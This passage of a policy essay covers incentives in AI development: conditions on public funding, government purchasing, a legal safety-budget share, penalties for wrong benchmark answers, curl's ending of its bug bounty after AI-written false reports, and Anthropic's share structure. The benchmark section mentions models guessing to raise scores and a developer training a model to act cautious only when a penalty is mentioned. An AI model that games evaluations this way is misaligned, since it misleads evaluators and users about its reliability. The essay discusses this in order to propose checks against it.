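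Mazzucato and Gernone would attach conditions to public funding for AI. A company that took the money would have to meet clear goals and high labour, social and environmental standards, be more open about its work, and share its profits with the public.

These conditions bind only companies that want the money. The US government paid for much of the early internet and GPS, so it could decide how they worked. Frontier AI developers have other sources of money, and the amounts are very different. The table includes an estimate from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) of Anthropic's commitments.

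| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| US federal AI research, per year, 2022–24 | Nearly $3 billion |
| Planned 2026 capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion |
| Anthropic's total commitments to buy computing | About $800 billion |
| US government health insurance, 2023 | $2.1 trillion |

The four technology companies planned to spend as much every day and a half as the federal government spent on AI research in a year. Acemoglu and colleagues think $3 billion is "surely enough money to move the needle". That amount may make a difference in neglected subjects, such as how to design AI that improves a doctor's decisions, but it can't change how large frontier models are.

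More grants also won't help much if academics pursue the same narrow rewards as companies. Birhane and colleagues found that almost every highly cited paper in their sample presented performance as a merit, and the people who wrote such papers often review grant applications. Many students supported by grants will later join the industry. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, companies hired close to 70% of new American AI PhDs in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. A funder that wants different research therefore has to change how it judges proposals as well as how much it spends.

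Governments may also want scale. Mazzucato and Valletti's *Governing AI in the Public Interest* (2025) reports that the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan aims to increase publicly controlled computing power 20-fold by 2030 and to cut the cost of public services by automating tasks. The plan combines a multibillion-pound public investment with £14 billion in commitments from technology companies. Arab News' *Governing AI for the public interest* notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control 67% of the cloud computing market, so a government that rents computing power may strengthen the companies it hoped to counterbalance.

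Public computing could still be very useful to researchers who can't afford their own. A university, for example, needs enough computing to test a developer's safety claims. How officials allocate computing time matters more than how much they provide. If they give it to whoever promises the highest benchmark score, they will fund more of what companies already do.

### Governments as customers

Governments have much more money to spend on AI as customers than as research funders. Acemoglu and colleagues report that public programmes paid for 43% of America's $4.9 trillion in health spending in 2023, and that public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Little of this money is spent on AI today, but hospitals and schools will buy a lot of it, and developers that want their business will have to build what they ask for.

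Financial incentives have worked before, at least for getting hospitals to adopt a technology. A 2009 US law offered hospitals money for using electronic health records and penalised those that didn't. About 10% of hospitals had such records then. Less than a decade later, nearly all did. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the public insurers Medicare and Medicaid could pay for care by nurse practitioners who use AI tools, which would give developers a reason to make tools for nurses.

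Purchasing has the same measurement problem as regulation. If a health service buys whichever diagnostic tool scores highest on a public test, developers will train for the test. The health service could instead announce now that from 2029 it will test every tool on its own unpublished cases and penalise confident mistakes much more heavily than answers marked as uncertain. Developers would have two years to build tools that indicate when their answers may be unreliable.

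A government can also consider outsiders when it buys, for example by refusing to buy from developers that don't give independent evaluators access. But a developer with huge private sales could afford to lose a small government contract, so this condition would work best if many agencies adopted it together.

Acemoglu and colleagues worry that public funding could protect weak ideas from competition, and suggest competitive prizes like those DARPA offers. But such a competition requires letting many publicly funded companies fail, and they doubt American politicians would tolerate that.

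### A fixed share for safety

In 2023 a group of researchers that included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

Developers seem to spend far less, although reliable figures are scarce. In the best-known case, an OpenAI safety team got only a small fraction of the computing power the company had promised it. Other OpenAI teams also worked on safety, so this team's share understates the company's total effort. Still, the case shows that a voluntary promise can go unmet even when it includes a specific number.

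A legal minimum would have some advantages over a subsidy, which changes little if capability work still pays much better. If the law reserves a fixed share of hours, the company can't move them to capability work, however well that pays. The reserved amount also grows with the company, and complying doesn't put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals have to comply too.

But the company would still choose which safety work to do. It could meet the quota using only work that also pleases customers, and never study whether its model could help someone attack a power station. An accountant could confirm that a third of the budget went to safety even if the danger to outsiders had stayed the same.

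A legislature could reduce this problem by sending part of the quota to independent researchers. It should count computing as well as money, since even well-paid safety researchers can do little with a large model without hardware to run it on. Public funders could concentrate on work that no customer will pay for. A third of the US federal AI research budget would be about $1 billion a year, which is a lot for such a small field.

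### A penalty for wrong answers

Benchmark makers could change one incentive with little effort. Language models sometimes invent plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

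Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, show that pretraining alone makes some errors very likely. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it.

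The remedy is to subtract points for mistakes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − 3 × (1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is above zero only if p is greater than 0.75, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. For any confidence threshold t, the right penalty is t / (1 − t). A 50% threshold needs a penalty of 1, and a 90% threshold needs a penalty of 9. (The paper's text gives 2 for a 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

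The choice of penalty can reverse a ranking. Two models might both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly.

| | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that always guesses | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Model that admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Researchers have written special tests for hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues think these achieve little while the famous benchmarks reward guessing. They would add a penalty for wrong answers to those benchmarks and state in the instructions how confident a model should be before answering, so that developers can't object that the rule was hidden. Some human exams already work this way, including India's entrance exams for engineering colleges.

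Few benchmark makers seem to have followed this advice. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, while the tenth might give some credit for admitting uncertainty. Two months later, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reported that the vast majority of evaluations still used right-or-wrong marking. One exception is a test of factual knowledge that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, which subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer.

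The slow adoption is understandable. A benchmark maker that changes its scoring can no longer compare new models with old ones, and a developer whose model drops to −20 will advertise its score on a different test. Large customers could help by asking for the penalised score before they buy.

The reform has limits too. A developer could train its model to be cautious only when the instructions mention a penalty, which ordinary users never do. Evaluators could catch this by asking the same questions with and without the instruction. With a single penalty, a wrong birthday also loses as many points as a wrong drug dose. And the case for the reform rests on mathematics and a survey of benchmarks, which don't show how much it would reduce hallucinations in practice. Benchmark makers should still try it, because it takes so little effort.

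### How curl stopped paying for false reports

The software project curl paid outsiders to find security flaws, but the reward began to attract guesses. Curl is a free program for transferring data. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* that it has perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars and other devices. The project started this bug bounty in 2019 and typically paid about $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a severe one.

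The bounty worked well for years. Stenberg reports in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that researchers found 87 real vulnerabilities and earned over $100,000. Then AI made it easy to write a long, convincing report about a flaw that didn't exist. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to under 5% in 2025. Three or four people each spent at least half an hour on every report, so the team was spending almost 30 person-hours on other reports for every vulnerability it confirmed.

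Filtering didn't solve this because somebody had to read a report before rejecting it. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowered the reputation of people who sent bad ones, but they could open a new account the following week. Stenberg also considered charging for each report, but decided that international payments would be a burden and that a fee would put off some honest researchers.

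Curl ended its bug bounty on 31 January 2026. Unlike a filter, this could stop false reports from being written at all. Someone who sends a hundred AI-written reports in the hope of one $500 payment has no reason to send any if there is no payment.

Stenberg wrote soon afterwards that the flood had "dried out substantially". But curl had also left HackerOne, which may have put some people off reporting. curl returned in March, still without a bounty, and reports soon arrived at about double the 2025 rate. This time the reports were good, and Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share of real vulnerabilities at 15–16% again. When someone on social media asked what curl had changed, the reply, apparently from Stenberg's account, bagder, was "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

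Better AI therefore probably explains much of the improvement in the reports. Payment can't fully explain the bad reports either, because HackerOne's figures showed no similar surge at other open-source projects that paid bounties. Ending the bounty probably removed a reason to send bad reports, but curl's experience doesn't show how large that effect was.

Stenberg also expected some skilled professionals to lose interest without pay. One researcher, Harry Sintonen, had earned $29,620 for 25 reports. It is hard to tell whether such professionals did lose interest, since so many other people now send accurate reports.

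The new problem is that the maintainers can barely keep up with those reports. They refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, and *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) called this break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Since 26 October, the maintainers have asked people to report less serious flaws in public, where anyone can help (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Invented reports had practically disappeared by then (Stenberg, 2026, *ignore the slop*).

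The curl project could abolish its bug bounty rewards because it ran the program. Benchmark makers can similarly decide what earns points, but nobody can cancel the rewards for releasing AI models quickly.

### Who controls Anthropic?

A developer's owners can decide how much priority the company gives profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, describes an unusual attempt to limit shareholders' influence. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

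The company also separates votes from profits by issuing five kinds of share.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% on most matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
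| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Yes |

This gives the founders a lot of freedom to refuse profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder holds about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The figures imply that the seven own roughly 10% of the company and would keep about 2% after the donations. If they then delayed a model and the company lost $1 billion in profit, they would bear about $20 million of the loss. They would keep their 50.1% of the votes until the founders' company had gone 90 days with fewer than three of them in it.

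But founders with this much control can also be reckless. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) describes SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI business. Musk has about 42% of its cash flow rights and over 80% of the votes. Other shareholders would have little power to make SpaceX more careful, just as Anthropic's shareholders would have little power to make it less careful.

Anthropic's trust is supposed to guard against this. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and can appoint and remove most of the directors. The four current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and a fifth seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. If so, the trust can restrain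 the founders only while the employees support it.

Investors don't seem to demand much in return for giving up control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with this structure have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. This may be because strong companies find it easier to insist on these terms, but other AI developers could probably copy Anthropic's structure without scaring investors away.

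Controlling the votes doesn't free the founders from competition. According to Mowshowitz, the filing shows that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build AI that can improve itself. Its $800 billion in computing commitments equals about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Revenue is growing fast, so the company may meet them comfortably, but it will have to keep selling better models.
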